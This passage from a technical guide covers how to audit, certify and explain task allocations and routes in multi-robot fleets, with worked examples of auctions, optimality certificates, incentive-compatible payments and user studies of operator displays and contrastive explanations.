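A custodian that holds the full record can also replay a decision without revealing trade secrets to the auditor. R1's maker deposits its cost software, and the custodian runs it with the recorded inputs and reports only whether the result is 4 minutes. The auditor then depends on the custodian's competence, security and independence, so an insurer with a stake in the outcome would be a poor choice. The contract should let the auditor watch a sample of replays and specify who receives the record if the custodian closes.

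## Checking that an allocation followed its own rule

An auditor with a trustworthy record of an auction can ask whether the auctioneer followed its rule, whether the resulting allocation was good, and whether the bids were honest. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. In the example, the auctioneer followed its rule, but the fleet still used 2 minutes more than it needed to. The auditor can't tell from either fact whether R2 really needs 5 minutes for T1.

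### Replaying the auction

To check an allocation, the auditor recomputes it from the recorded list of invited robots, the bids in the order the auctioneer received them, the point in that order at which bidding closed, and the award rule. For T1, only the bids of 5 and 8 came before the close, so R2 wins. This result and the other two awards match the log.

The auditor can run a copy of the auctioneer's software, as PeerReview's witnesses do, or write a new program from the rule in the contract. A copy reproduces any bugs in the original. If the software compared bids as text, "10" would come before "9", and a bid of 10 minutes would beat a bid of 9 in both the auction and the replay. A separately written program would catch this, and for a lowest-bid rule it needs only a few lines.

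The new program's result may also differ from the log when nothing is wrong. If R1 and R2 both bid 5 for T1, an award to either satisfies the rule. *Decentralized Combinatorial Auctions for Multi-Unit Resource Allocation* (2018) makes the same point about a more complicated auction, where several outcomes may satisfy the rule for choosing winners. The auditor should therefore test whether the award satisfied the rule, and require an identical result only if the record includes the tie-break.

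The auctioneer's log is enough to check what happened, but replaying the auction with one input changed takes more evidence. If the auditor moves R1's bid ahead of the close, R2 is free to bid for T2. R2 never sent that bid, so the auditor has to calculate it from R2's software and recorded inputs.

When robots run the auction separately without exchanging messages, the auditor has to rerun it once with each robot's estimates and compare the results. In *Communication-Free Distributed Multi-Robot Task Allocation under Partial Observations Using Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Filtering*, each robot also scales its bids to add up to 1 across all tasks, so a bid of 0.4 is hard to interpret without that robot's other bids.

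### Replaying an agreement without an auctioneer

The consensus-based bundle algorithm is much harder to replay. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced it for fleets without an auctioneer, in which each vehicle takes several tasks. Each bid is a score, and the highest wins. Subtracting each cost in the example from 20 gives its score, so R1 bids 16 for T1, R2 bids 15 and R3 bids 12.

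*Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) describes the algorithm's two phases. In the first, each robot builds a bundle by adding one task at a time, choosing greedily among the tasks for which it can beat the best bid it knows of. It keeps separate lists of the tasks in the order it added them and in the order it plans to do them. It also lists the winning bid and winner for every task, and the time of its latest information about each of the other robots.

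In the second phase, neighbouring robots exchange these lists and resolve conflicts. A robot that learns it has been outbid for a task releases that task and every task it added afterwards. Suppose each robot may take two tasks, and R1 has chosen T1 and then T2. R1 calculated its score for T2 assuming it would also do T1. If a fourth robot joins and outbids R1 for T1, that score is out of date, so R1 gives up both tasks and builds a new bundle. R1 has followed the rule, though an auditor might mistake the release of T2 for a fault because no robot outbid R1 for it.

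#### Why the order of messages matters

The original algorithm requires all robots to exchange lists synchronously. Johnson and colleagues describe an asynchronous version in which each robot works on its own schedule. A table of more than 30 rules determines what a robot does with an incoming message. The action depends on which robot the sender and the receiver each list as the winner, on the two bids, and often on their time stamps. The receiver may adopt the new entry, keep its own, clear the entry, or renew the time stamp on its own bid, and it may or may not pass the information on.

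Suppose R1 sends R3 a claim to T2 and, shortly afterwards, a withdrawal. If the messages arrive in that order, R3 ends up listing T2 as free. If the withdrawal arrives first, it changes nothing, because R3 already lists T2 as free. R3 then accepts the claim and lists R1 as the winner, because the table doesn't require a time stamp check when the receiver lists the claimed task as free. R3 passes the claim on, R1 answers with an empty bid, and R3 corrects its list, but R3 may have filled its bundle with other tasks in the meantime.

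The auditor therefore needs the order in which each robot received its messages. In one test by Johnson and colleagues, eight robots dividing 35 tasks broadcast 956 messages, most of them within a tenth of a second. If every robot heard all the others, the auditor would have 6,692 receipts to put in order, which is possible if each robot numbers its receipts. Each log also has to show when the robot changed its bundle, because robots build bundles and exchange lists at the same time.

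Inaccurate clocks can change the result. Suppose R1 bids 16 for T1 shortly after R2 bids 15, but R1's clock is half a second slow, so its bid carries the earlier time stamp. R3 already lists R1 as the winner when R2's claim arrives. R2's bid is lower and older, so with accurate clocks R3 would keep R1. But the slow clock makes R2's bid appear newer, so under the table's rules R3 switches to R2. R1 can correct this in a later exchange. An investigator should correct the clocks when reconstructing events, but the replay has to use the wrong time stamps the robots used.

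The asynchronous algorithm never stops running, so each robot must judge from its own information whether the allocation has settled. The log should record when each robot decided it had settled and started driving. It should also record the maximum bundle length. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) examines how this setting affects total travel and the longest route.

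#### What the algorithm guarantees

Choi and colleagues prove that the robots converge on a conflict-free allocation, even if they start with inconsistent information, provided that the scores meet certain conditions. Johnson and colleagues state that the total score is guaranteed to be at least 50% of the best possible, and report that test results came within 93% of the optimum.

The main condition is diminishing returns, or submodularity, which means that a task must not become more valuable to a robot because the robot already has others. Two deliveries to the same shelf violate this condition, because the second takes little extra travel only if the robot is already going there. In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), which applies the algorithm to satellites, the scores do not strictly meet the condition, so the software "warps"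 them before bidding. An auditor of such a system needs the original score and the warping formula as well as the bid.

The 50% guarantee is also of little use when a fleet's goal is to minimise time. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes the guarantees for minimising total cost as considerably weaker than those for maximising total score. Converting costs to scores by subtracting each cost from a fixed number does not help. In the example, where that number is 20, the best allocation takes 20 minutes and scores 60 − 20 = 40. The guarantee allows half that score, which corresponds to 40 minutes, but even the worst of the six possible allocations takes only 27. If the owner subtracted costs from 100 instead, the guarantee would allow 160 minutes.

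The software's settings can also prevent agreement. Mirzaei and Esposito (2014), in *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols*, modelled this family of auctions in Alloy, a formal language with a tool that searches for counterexamples among all cases up to a chosen size. They found that some combinations of bidding policies never reach a conflict-free allocation. They also found that robots can prevent agreement by continuing to bid for tasks they have lost, and they treat a ban on such bids as a necessary condition. Lott and Honary's version lets an outbid robot bid again later, so an auditor has to know which version each robot ran. Such a search can reveal a fault before the fleet starts work, but finding no fault with three robots does not rule one out in a fleet of 100.

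### A certificate that 20 minutes was the minimum

With three robots and three tasks, an auditor can judge an allocation by adding up the total for each of the six possible allocations and comparing them. With 20 robots and 20 tasks, there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possibilities, far too many to compare. A certificate of optimality is a short list of numbers that proves no allocation has a lower total, so the auditor doesn't have to try them all.

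In the example, R1, R2 and R3 have prices 4, 5 and 8, and T1, T2 and T3 have prices 0, 1 and 2. These prices exist only for the calculation. Each cell compares the sum of the robot's price and the task's price with the cost.

| | T1 (price 0) | T2 (price 1) | T3 (price 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (price 4) | 4, cost 4 | 5, cost 7 | 6, cost 9 |
| R2 (price 5) | 5, cost 5 | 6, cost 6 | 7, cost 12 |
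| R3 (price 8) | 8, cost 8 | 9, cost 9 | 10, cost 10 |

In every cell, the robot's price and the task's price add up to no more than the cost. Every allocation uses each robot once and each task once, so the prices of its three pairs total 4 + 5 + 8 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 20, and no allocation can cost less than 20 minutes. Assigning R1 to T1, R2 to T2 and R3 to T3 costs exactly 20, so that allocation is optimal. The actual allocation cost 22 minutes, 2 more than the optimum.

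The table also shows that the entire 2-minute loss comes from sending R1 to T2. That pairing takes 7 minutes, but its prices sum to 5, while R2 on T1 and R3 on T3 each take exactly the sum of their prices. For 20 robots and 20 tasks, the auditor would have 400 sums to check, which a spreadsheet can do instantly.

An auditor can often use a certificate even when some costs are missing. The messages sent after the late bid do not include R1's cost for T3 or R2's costs for T2 and T3. To prove that no allocation takes less than 20 minutes, the auditor only has to know that these costs are at least 6, 6 and 7 minutes, respectively. Dividing the distance by the robot's top speed may establish these minimums. The auditor still needs R2's unsent cost for T2 to show that 20 minutes was attainable.

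A certificate is valid for one objective. If the owner wants the last task to finish as early as possible, the minimum is 9 minutes, while in both the 20-minute and the 22-minute allocations the last task finishes at minute 10. The minimum is 9 because T3 takes at least 9 minutes whichever robot does it, and every robot finishes by minute 9 if R1 does T3, R2 does T1 and R3 does T2.

#### Prices from an auction

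The auction in the example produces no such prices, but others do. Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, describes auctions in which bidders raise the prices of the things they want. To apply one to robots, give each task a surcharge that starts at 0. A robot without a task picks the one with the lowest cost plus surcharge. It then raises that surcharge by the gap to its second choice plus a small fixed amount, ε. A robot that loses its task to another bids again. With ε = 0.25 minutes, the example needs three bids:

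| Bidder | Cost plus surcharge for T1, T2, T3 | Choice | New surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 4, 7, 9 | T1 | 3 + 0.25 = 3.25 |
| R2 | 8.25, 6, 12 | T2 | 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 |
| R3 | 11.25, 11.5, 10 | T3 | 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 |

Subtracting each surcharge from 3.25 gives task prices of 0, 0.75 and 1.75. The highest robot prices that keep the sum for each robot and task within that pair's cost are again 4, 5 and 8. The six prices add up to 19.5, so no allocation can take less than 19.5 minutes. Because all the costs are whole minutes, the minimum must be 20.

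Bertsekas shows that for n robots the allocation's total cost is within n × ε of the optimum (0.75 minutes here), and that the allocation is optimal if the costs are whole numbers and ε is below 1/n. A smaller ε gives a tighter certificate but may need many more bids when several robots compete for a few similar tasks, and if ε is 0 the auction may never end. Bertsekas's remedy is to start with a large ε and reduce it in stages, starting each stage with the prices from the last.

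The operator can calculate the prices overnight from the recorded costs, whatever method the fleet used during the day. The auditor need not trust the program that calculated them, since wrong prices would either violate one of the inequalities or add up to a weaker bound.

#### Where certificates become hard

Such short proofs require each robot to do one task at a cost that doesn't depend on the other robots. Suppose three loads are waiting, a robot can carry two at once, and any trip takes 10 minutes. The fleet needs two trips, or 20 minutes of robot time. If each load has a price, no two prices may add up to more than 10, so all three can add up to at most 15. Even the best choice of prices therefore proves only that the fleet needs at least 15 minutes.

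An operator can assign costs to whole bundles instead, but 20 tasks already form 1,350 different bundles of up to three. According to *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026), finding the best allocation of bundles is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In the system it proposes, robots calculate the costs of their own bundles, and a central program chooses among them. Such optimisation programs usually report a lower bound on the total cost with their solution. The operator should store both, although an auditor cannot check the bound by hand.

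An allocation is also harder to check when robots' schedules depend on each other. If R1 and R2 have to lift a pallet together, R1's part is worthless unless R2 arrives too. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025) points out that such dependencies remove the usual guarantees of auctions and can stop decentralised methods from converging. Some dependencies become known only after the work has started, in which case the fairest test is whether the allocation was good given what the robots knew at the time. The auditor may have to settle for comparing it with the best alternative that a second program can find.

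### Comparing bids with what the tasks really cost

A certificate is only as reliable as the costs used to compute it. Suppose R2 bids 5 minutes for tasks like T1 but takes 6.5 on average over 40 of them, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is 1.5 / √40, or about 0.24 minutes, so the gap of 1.5 minutes is more than six standard errors. If the 40 delays were independent, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But if the tasks came from five shifts, and a blocked aisle slowed every trip within a shift equally, they would amount to only five independent observations. The standard error would then be 0.67 minutes, and the gap would be just over two standard errors.

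If each task takes R2 30% longer than it estimated, the true times are 6.5, 7.8 and 15.6 minutes. The best allocation is still R1 on T1, R2 on T2 and R3 on T3. It takes 21.8 minutes and the actual allocation takes 23.5, so the late bid added 1.7 minutes instead of 2.

#### Innocent causes

In *Learning Task Performance in Market-Based Task Allocation*, Pippin and Christensen list several reasons why honest robots underestimate costs. A robot may use a rough formula because an exact calculation would take too long, its hardware may be worn, or its model of its own condition may be wrong.

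The auction itself can also make winning robots overrun their bids. Suppose two robots always need 6 minutes but each independently bids 5 or 7 with equal probability. Neither robot is biased, since its bids average 6. But the lower bid wins, so the winning bid is 5 three times out of four and averages 5.5, and the winner overruns by half a minute on average. An auditor should therefore compare R2's overrun with those of R1 and R3 on similar tasks. If all three overrun by 1.5 minutes, the cause is not specific to R2.

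An auctioneer can correct for such errors. In Pippin and Christensen's method, the auctioneer compares each robot's estimates with the actual times, learns a correction factor for that robot, and multiplies its later bids by that factor. They tested the method only in simulation, with six robots, two to four of which typically took two or three times as long as they had estimated. The correction raised the team's performance by up to 10%. This was less than they expected because, even without the correction, slow robots fell behind, added the delay to their next bids, and so won fewer tasks.

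Because the auctioneer corrects bids before comparing them, the auditor has to check that the award went to the lowest corrected bid. With a correction factor of 1.3, R2's bid of 5 is treated as 6.5. The record must include the factor used at the time, because a later replay with an updated factor may give a different winner.

#### When an owner gains from a false bid

A company that owns the whole fleet has no reason to make its robots bid falsely. Separate owners may have one, depending on how the warehouse pays them. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) explains that if each winner is paid the amount of its bid, a rational bidder asks for more than its cost. For example, R1 needs 4 minutes for T1, but if its owner expects R2 to bid 5, R1 can bid 4.9 and still win.

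Comparing bids with actual times may not expose an inflated bid, because R1 could drive slowly and take the 4.9 minutes it bid. The auditor would have to look at R1's speed along the route, or at how long another robot needs for the same trip. Proof that a robot completed its task is not enough either. In *RODEO* (2026), a checking program takes the log that the robot supplied for a cleaning task, replays it in a simulator, and releases the payment only if, for example, the gripper opened at the bin. This checks the work but not whether the price was honest.

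A second-price auction removes the reason to exaggerate, at least when there is only one task. The lowest bidder still wins, but the warehouse pays it the second-lowest bid. If R1 bids its true cost of 4 for T1 and the next-lowest bid is 5, it receives 5 and gains 1. Any other bid below 5 earns the same, and a bid above 5 loses the task. Bidding below 4 changes the result only if R1 underbids a rival that also bid below 4, and then R1 wins at a loss. *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation* (2014) calls this property incentive compatibility, meaning that a true report is best whatever the others report.

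Mirzaei and Esposito note that the property can fail when more tasks follow, because bidders may hold back for a later one. R1 is in this position. If it stays out of the auction for T1, R2 wins that task, and R1 can win T2 with its honest bid of 7. R3's bid of 9 sets the price, so R1 gains 2 instead of 1. R1's owner would therefore profit from the late bid under second-price rules. An auditor cannot tell from a single late bid whether it was intentional, but could check whether R1 is late more often when a better-paid task comes next.

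The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends second-price payments to all the tasks at once. The planner finds the allocation with the lowest total cost. It then pays each robot the lowest total cost possible without that robot, minus the other robots' costs in the chosen allocation.

Suppose a human crew could do any one task at a cost equivalent to 15 minutes. Without R1, doing all three tasks would cost at least 29. With R1, the other two robots cost 6 + 10 = 16, so R1 receives 29 − 16 = 13. Similarly, R2 receives 14 and R3 receives 15. R1 can no longer gain by staying out of T1, but the warehouse pays the equivalent of 42 minutes for 20 minutes of work. The incentive to be honest also depends on the planner finding the cheapest allocation, which is difficult for bundles.

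*SPARCAS* (2019) applies this mechanism to robots meeting at an intersection. Each robot calculates the same allocation and payments, so they need no central planner, and an auditor can compare the robots' results.

Second prices do not protect against owners who cooperate. If one company owned both R1 and R2, it could keep R2 out of the auction for T1, and the price paid to R1 would rise from 5 to R3's 8. Because the losing bids determine what the warehouse pays, an auditor has to check them as carefully as the winning one, which conflicts with the owners' wish to keep their costs secret. *Secure and Private Vickrey Auction Protocols* (2023) addresses this conflict with a cryptographic step in which bidders check the final price against bids they committed to earlier. This check can expose a manipulated price, but it would miss R2's absence because R2 never committed to a bid.

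## Showing and explaining joint behaviour to people

An operator who sees R1 driving towards T2 has only seconds to decide whether to step in, while an auditor can spend days studying replays and prices. The operator therefore needs a display of what the fleet is doing and a way to ask about anything that looks odd.

### What a live display should show

Many designers start from the situation-awareness model of agent transparency (SAT), which Jessie Chen and colleagues set out in 2014. The model sorts what a display shows into three levels: what the system is doing (level 1), why it is doing it (level 2), and what it predicts will happen (level 3). The table applies these levels to the late bid.

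| Level | Operator's question | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is happening? | R1 is driving to T2, R2 to T1 and R3 to T3 |
| 2 | Why? | R1's bid of 4 for T1 arrived 0.3 seconds after bidding closed |
| 3 | What happens next? | The tasks will take 22 robot minutes and the last will finish at minute 10; swapping R1 and R2 now would save up to 2 minutes |

R1's own software can supply the robot's destination and arrival time. The other entries have to come from the auctioneer, or from a program that has the costs of all three robots.

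#### Two experiments with pairs of operators

Chen, Mercado and others tested the model with one operator and simulated vehicles. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, used real robots and two operators at a time. They asked 18 students, working in pairs, to move six objects to a goal area with nine robots. Each pair had eight minutes and could score up to 8 points. The students gave commands on a tablet that showed the camera's view with graphics on top. Every pair played four times in random order, once with each of these displays:

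- The blank display gave no information from the robots.
- The central display showed each robot's status and heading beside it, along with the other operator's commands, but only for robots in view.
- The peripheral display had panels at the edge of the screen that listed all robots and objects, warned of faults, and logged the last three commands of the other operator.
- The combined display had all of these features.

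The choice of display made no significant difference to the points scored (p = 0.135). The students reported getting more and better information from the combined display, and most of them liked it best. It also helped them most in understanding their partner's intentions. But they rated it below both the central and the peripheral display for clarity and for understanding what the robots were doing. They felt least frustrated with the peripheral display, which kept information available without covering the robots.

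Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, repeated the game with 14 other students, who controlled simulated robots through a web browser. This time the combined display came first for understanding the robots and for trust, though the central display was still slightly ahead on clarity. Points again did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.328). Patel and colleagues suggest that the students in the first experiment had less attention for the screen because they had to avoid bumping into robots. If so, a worker who walks among the robots needs a sparser display than a supervisor in a control room.

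Neither experiment shows that a richer display improves a fleet's work. Patel and colleagues think practice hid any effect, since pairs improved from one game to the next. In the remote version, most pairs also finished before the eight minutes were up, so their scores had little room to differ.

The experiments provide even less evidence about the separate levels of SAT. Patel and colleagues assign features of both the central and the peripheral display to all three levels, so they mainly compared where and how much information appears. Their level 3 features were the other operator's commands, from which a person might guess what comes next, and included no forecasts such as arrival times. A supplier therefore cannot cite these results as evidence that showing reasons or predictions helps.

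#### When detail helps and when it burdens

Patel and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that coarse information often harms decisions, trust and awareness, while detailed information typically takes more mental effort. The right level of detail depends partly on how many decisions the operator has to follow. At the site with 600 tasks an hour, an auction ends every six seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read a reason for each award.

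A sensible display would always show level 1 for every robot. It would add the reason only when something unusual happens, such as when the auctioneer leaves out a bid lower than the winning one. It would show a forecast when the operator still has a choice to make. The late bid meets both conditions for the first minute or so, but once R1 reaches T2, the message belongs in a report for the engineer.

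Operators also need to talk to each other. In a further test by Patel and colleagues, 14 students compared a video call, a shared display, both and neither, and rated the combination best. The call alone helped them understand their partner better, and the display alone helped them understand the robots better.

Another 20 students each worked alone while the gap between screen updates varied from 0 to 2.5 seconds. Gaps of up to half a second caused little trouble, but with gaps of 2 seconds or more the students took significantly longer and found the work more demanding. The bidding window for T1 is 2 seconds long, so an operator whose screen updates that slowly could miss the whole auction.

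### Asking "why this and not that?"

A display cannot cover every question in advance. An operator who asks why R1 is doing T2 usually has an alternative in mind, such as R1 doing T1. This alternative is called the foil, and an answer that compares it with the actual result is a contrastive explanation. Such an answer can be short because it covers only the differences between the two, leaving out R3, which does T3 either way. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites social science research showing that people explain things to each other this way, giving a few key factors instead of a complete chain of causes.

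#### AITA: refuting a foil without revealing every cost

Explaining a joint decision well may require revealing information that another party wants to keep private. Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020) address this problem in *'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'* with a program called AITA, which allocates tasks to people. The same problem arises when robots have separate owners.

AITA uses everyone's costs to simulate a negotiation among the team members. It makes the first offer. If anyone rejects it, the next member proposes the remaining allocation with the lowest cost to them, and so on. AITA predicts the outcome by working backwards from the last possible offer, choosing at each step what is best for the member whose turn it is. Zahedi and colleagues call the result fair because every member would accept it, expecting to do no better by rejecting it.

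Real team members have to guess one another's costs, so they may still object by proposing a foil. AITA restarts the simulated negotiation from the foil, using the true costs, and shows the rejections and counter-offers that follow. The negotiation ends with an allocation whose cost to the objector is no lower than that of the original allocation. Zahedi and colleagues argue that AITA can always refute a foil in this way if it chose the original allocation itself. The explanation reveals only the costs needed to follow the negotiation.

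Suppose the three robots have separate owners, all bids arrive on time, and R3's owner asks why R3 must spend 10 minutes on T3 when it could do T1 in 8 and leave T3 to R1. A refutation might begin with R1 rejecting the swap because its work would rise from 4 minutes to 9. That step would show R3's owner two of R1's costs and none of R2's. But an owner who asks about one swap after another could collect most of the cost table. The operator should therefore record the questions and perhaps limit their number.

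Zahedi and colleagues tested AITA on 38 students, who imagined sharing out work in a restaurant kitchen and in a class project, and on 40 graduate students, who imagined writing a paper together. In all three scenarios, a majority considered AITA's allocation fair. Those of the 38 who preferred a foil rated three explanations from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Explanation | Understandable | Convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
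| Kitchen, three tasks | Others would refuse, without details | 4.5 | 2.33 |
| | All costs for all allocations | 4.3 | 4 |
| | Simulated negotiation | 4.5 | 4 |
| Class project, five tasks | Others would refuse, without details | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| | All costs for all allocations | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| | Simulated negotiation | 3.8 | 4.4 |

People easily understood the bare claim that others would refuse, but few found it convincing. With three tasks, the negotiation convinced people as well as full disclosure did and revealed less. With five tasks, it was more convincing than full disclosure but harder to follow. These averages come from a minority of the 38 students, none of whom had to do the work. The graduate students saw only the negotiation, and those who objected found it moderately convincing. Zahedi and colleagues also did not test whether people would notice if a refutation used wrong costs,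 which matters more to an auditor than whether the explanation is persuasive.

The length of the explanations may limit the method in larger teams. In simulations with two people and five tasks, the longest explanation had 8 steps out of a possible 31. People who underestimated their colleagues' costs needed longer explanations, while those who overestimated them usually had no objection.

#### CE-MRS: comparing two complete plans

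Schneider and colleagues' program CE-MRS explains plans that include a schedule and routes as well as an allocation. It works in four steps:

1. It builds the foil plan. The user asks one or more questions of the form "Why is this robot not assigned to this task?", and the planner calculates a schedule and routes for the alternative. The foil is infeasible if a robot lacks a required capability, if a task would start before another that it depends on, or if no route exists. In that case CE-MRS gives the cause.
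2. It compares the plans. It lists every task that would go to a different robot, and calculates the percentage change in the time for the whole plan, for each task and for each robot.
3. It filters the differences. It keeps every change of robot, but only those time differences that exceed 10%. Schneider and colleagues chose this threshold by simulating foils for their own application.
4. It phrases the result by filling in sentence templates. It adds the robots' capabilities and the task's requirements, and also the robots' speeds where these might account for a difference.

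In the example, the operator asks why R1 is not on T1 and R2 is not on T2. With that assignment, R1's work would fall from 7 minutes to 4 (43%), and R2's would rise from 5 to 6 (20%). T1 would take 20% less time and T2 14% less. CE-MRS would report these four differences but leave out the time for the whole plan, because the last task finishes at minute 10 in both cases.

The operator would therefore not learn that the foil saves 2 robot minutes. CE-MRS does not calculate total robot time. If the owner added this measure, the filter would remove it because 2 minutes out of 22 is only 9%. The threshold should depend on the measure, and the owner's main objective should always appear, even if the change is small.

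The explanation should also make clear what each percentage is a percentage of. In one of Schneider and colleagues' examples, a plan that grows from 45.55 to 63.4 minutes is described as taking "32% more time". The increase is 39% of the original time but about 33% of the average of the two times, so the program apparently divides by the average.

#### What users could and could not do with it

Schneider and colleagues compared CE-MRS with an earlier method, CMAoE, which presents the time differences between two plans in a table. They randomly assigned 11 people to each method. Every participant reviewed six emergency-response plans with four robots and seven tasks. Two came from correct data, and the other four each came from data in which the researchers had planted five errors, such as an ambulance listed as having a forklift.

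Participants with CE-MRS repaired 62.7% of the 20 errors, compared with 29.5% for those with CMAoE. They also made fewer unnecessary changes, an average of 1.33 compared with 5.24.

The advantage came from errors in the robots' capabilities and the tasks' requirements, because CE-MRS prints both in its explanations. When such an error made a foil impossible, CMAoE reported only that it could not run the foil. For errors in the robots' speeds, the two groups did about equally well. A plain list of the relevant input data might therefore have helped almost as much as the contrastive explanation. The study did not include such a list, so it cannot separate the effect of showing the data from the effect of the contrast.

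CE-MRS did not help people judge whether the final plan was correct. At the end of a scenario, participants judged this correctly 18.2% of the time with CE-MRS and 22.7% of the time with CMAoE. Errors remained in 75% of the CE-MRS scenarios and in all of the CMAoE scenarios. If these percentages cover the same scenarios, someone who always answered that errors remained would have been right 75% of the time with CE-MRS and 100% of the time with CMAoE. Most participants evidently approved plans that were still wrong.

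The participants' judgments before they saw any explanation were also a weak safeguard. The CE-MRS group judged 77.3% of the plans correctly and the CMAoE group 69.7%. Calling every plan faulty would have scored 66.7%, since four of the six were faulty.

### What this means for human approval

A person's approval is weak evidence that a plan is correct, even if the person has just used a good explanation to repair several errors. Repairing errors may make people overconfident, although the study did not test this. A contract that requires "human approval of every plan" should therefore also state what the approver must check and which programs check the rest.

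People can notice that an ambulance has no forklift because they know things about ambulances that are not in the data, but they are bad at confirming that nothing else is wrong. Two other checks don't require a person to think of the right alternative to ask about. A program can compare every robot's listed capabilities with its maker's data sheet, and an optimality certificate can show whether a better allocation exists under the chosen objective.

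An approval, like an override, needs an entry that shows what the person knew at the time. If the screen showed 22 minutes without mentioning a late bid, the approver had little reason to object. An owner can also measure how reliable its approvers are by including faulty plans in training and counting how many they approve.

### Routes that a person can check by eye

A supervisor approving routes mainly wants to know that no two robots will collide. The supervisor cannot tell this from a single drawing of all the routes, because two lines may cross at a point that the robots pass several minutes apart.

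Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, build on an idea that Almagor and Lahijanian published in 2020. They cut the plan into periods of time, called segments, and draw one picture for each. Within a segment, no place belongs to more than one robot's route, so the lines in a picture never cross. In this example, the letters are places in the warehouse:

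| Minute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | A | X | B | C | D |
| R2 | E | F | G | X | H |

To find the segments, the program starts at minute 0 and adds minutes until a robot enters a place that another robot has visited in the same segment. This happens at minute 3, when R2 enters X, which the other robot has already visited. The first picture therefore covers minutes 0 to 2, and the second covers minutes 3 and 4. For a finished plan, this method is quick and always gives the fewest possible segments.

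The segments can also make the plan less sensitive to delays. If R1 stops for a minute at X during the first segment, R2 cannot run into it, because R2's path does not pass through X until the second segment. This works only if both robots finish one segment before either starts the next, and if the map allows for the robots' size.

But neither picture shows the move from minute 2 to minute 3. If two robots swapped places during that move, both pictures would still look safe. The planner rules out swaps, but a supervisor who is supposed to check the planner should see that move as well. *MAPS-X* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) applies segments to robots that move continuously instead of from place to place. There, each segment begins when the previous one ends, so no movement is left out.

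#### Why short explanations are hard to find

Cutting up a finished plan is easy, but finding a plan that needs only a few pictures is NP-hard, even for two robots. Ordinary route planning for a fixed number of robots becomes only moderately harder as the map grows. Planning with segments is harder because the planner must also track every place the robots have visited since the last cut, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

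Plans with few pictures also tend to be longer. In an example by Kottinger and colleagues, four robots drive through an intersection. Their short routes need two pictures, but longer routes that never cross each other need only one. An ordinary shortest-path search within the researchers' program failed to find the one-picture plan in 15 minutes. A search that counted segments instead of distance found it in 0.05 seconds.

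That search is too slow on large maps because it has to store so many histories. Kottinger and colleagues' most practical method instead treats every place on another robot's route as closed for the whole segment. It can miss plans that exist. With 30 robots on a 33 by 33 grid, it reduced the number of pictures from about 24 to 6 in roughly the same computing time as a standard planner, but the robots had to travel further.

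The extra distance can also affect the allocation. If R1 needs an extra minute to complete T1 on a route that is easier to check, its cost rises from 4 to 5, the same as R2's, and the tie-break determines which robot gets the task. The record should therefore show whether the planner was set to keep the number of pictures low when the robots calculated their bids.

Kottinger and colleagues cite research showing that the brain detects crossing lines early in visual processing, and a study of how experts explain planned movements, but they did not test the pictures on people. The cited work makes it plausible that a supervisor can check a picture of three robots at a glance. It is less clear that the same supervisor would find one crossing among the lines of 30 robots.

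### "Why is this robot waiting?"

Supervisors also ask about individual robots. In 2022, Brandão and colleagues published a taxonomy of the questions people ask about multi-robot routes and the explanations they prefer, based on a user study. Schneider and colleagues place CE-MRS in two of its categories: questions about the plan, and explanations based on measures of the problem, such as time. A buyer could use such a taxonomy as a checklist of questions a system should be able to answer.

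In *Explanation Generation for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Path Finding with Optimal Resource Utilization*, Bogatarkan and Erdem (2020) answer 14 types of question: four about waiting, four about charging, five about the route, and one about why no plan exists. They write the rules for a valid plan as a logic program, and a general-purpose solver searches for plans that satisfy them.

To answer "Why does Robot 2 wait at Cell 8?", their program adds a rule against waiting there and searches again. If the solver finds a plan, Robot 2 does not have to wait, and the program presents the alternative. Otherwise, the program lets the solver break the other rules at a penalty and reports which ones the solver had to break, such as the rule against collisions. If no plan exists at all, the program can suggest removing an obstacle.

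*Flexible and Explainable Solutions for Multi-Agent Path Finding Problems* (Bogatarkan, 2021) describes two plans for a pair of robots that both have to pass through Cells 7 and 6. In the first plan, Robot 2 waits and Robot 1 goes first. When an engineer asks about the wait, the program reports that Robot 2 does not have to wait and offers a second plan in which Robot 1 waits instead.

In Bogatarkan and Erdem's example, the engineer next asks why Robot 1 is waiting in the second plan. The program's answer is that Robot 1 has to wait because the robots would otherwise collide at Cell 7. But Robot 1 did not wait in the first plan. The answer is true only because the program still applies the rule from the first question, which forbids Robot 2 to wait. If the engineer had started with the second plan and asked about Robot 1 first, the result could have been that Robot 1 did not have to wait.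 One of the robots has to wait, but it can be either. An interface that carries over restrictions from earlier questions should list them.

Answering can also be slow. With two robots on a floor of 30 cells, the program averaged less than half a second for every type of question, but with four robots the averages ranged from about 3 to 100 seconds. With two robots on a floor twice as large, some questions about charging took almost two hours. Bogatarkan and Erdem cut this to about three minutes by limiting each search to 100 seconds and accepting the best result found by then. Three minutes is acceptable for an engineer studying a warehouse layout, but too slow for an operator with a robot blocking an aisle. Bogatarkan and Erdem did not test whether people understood the answers.

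### Justification and history

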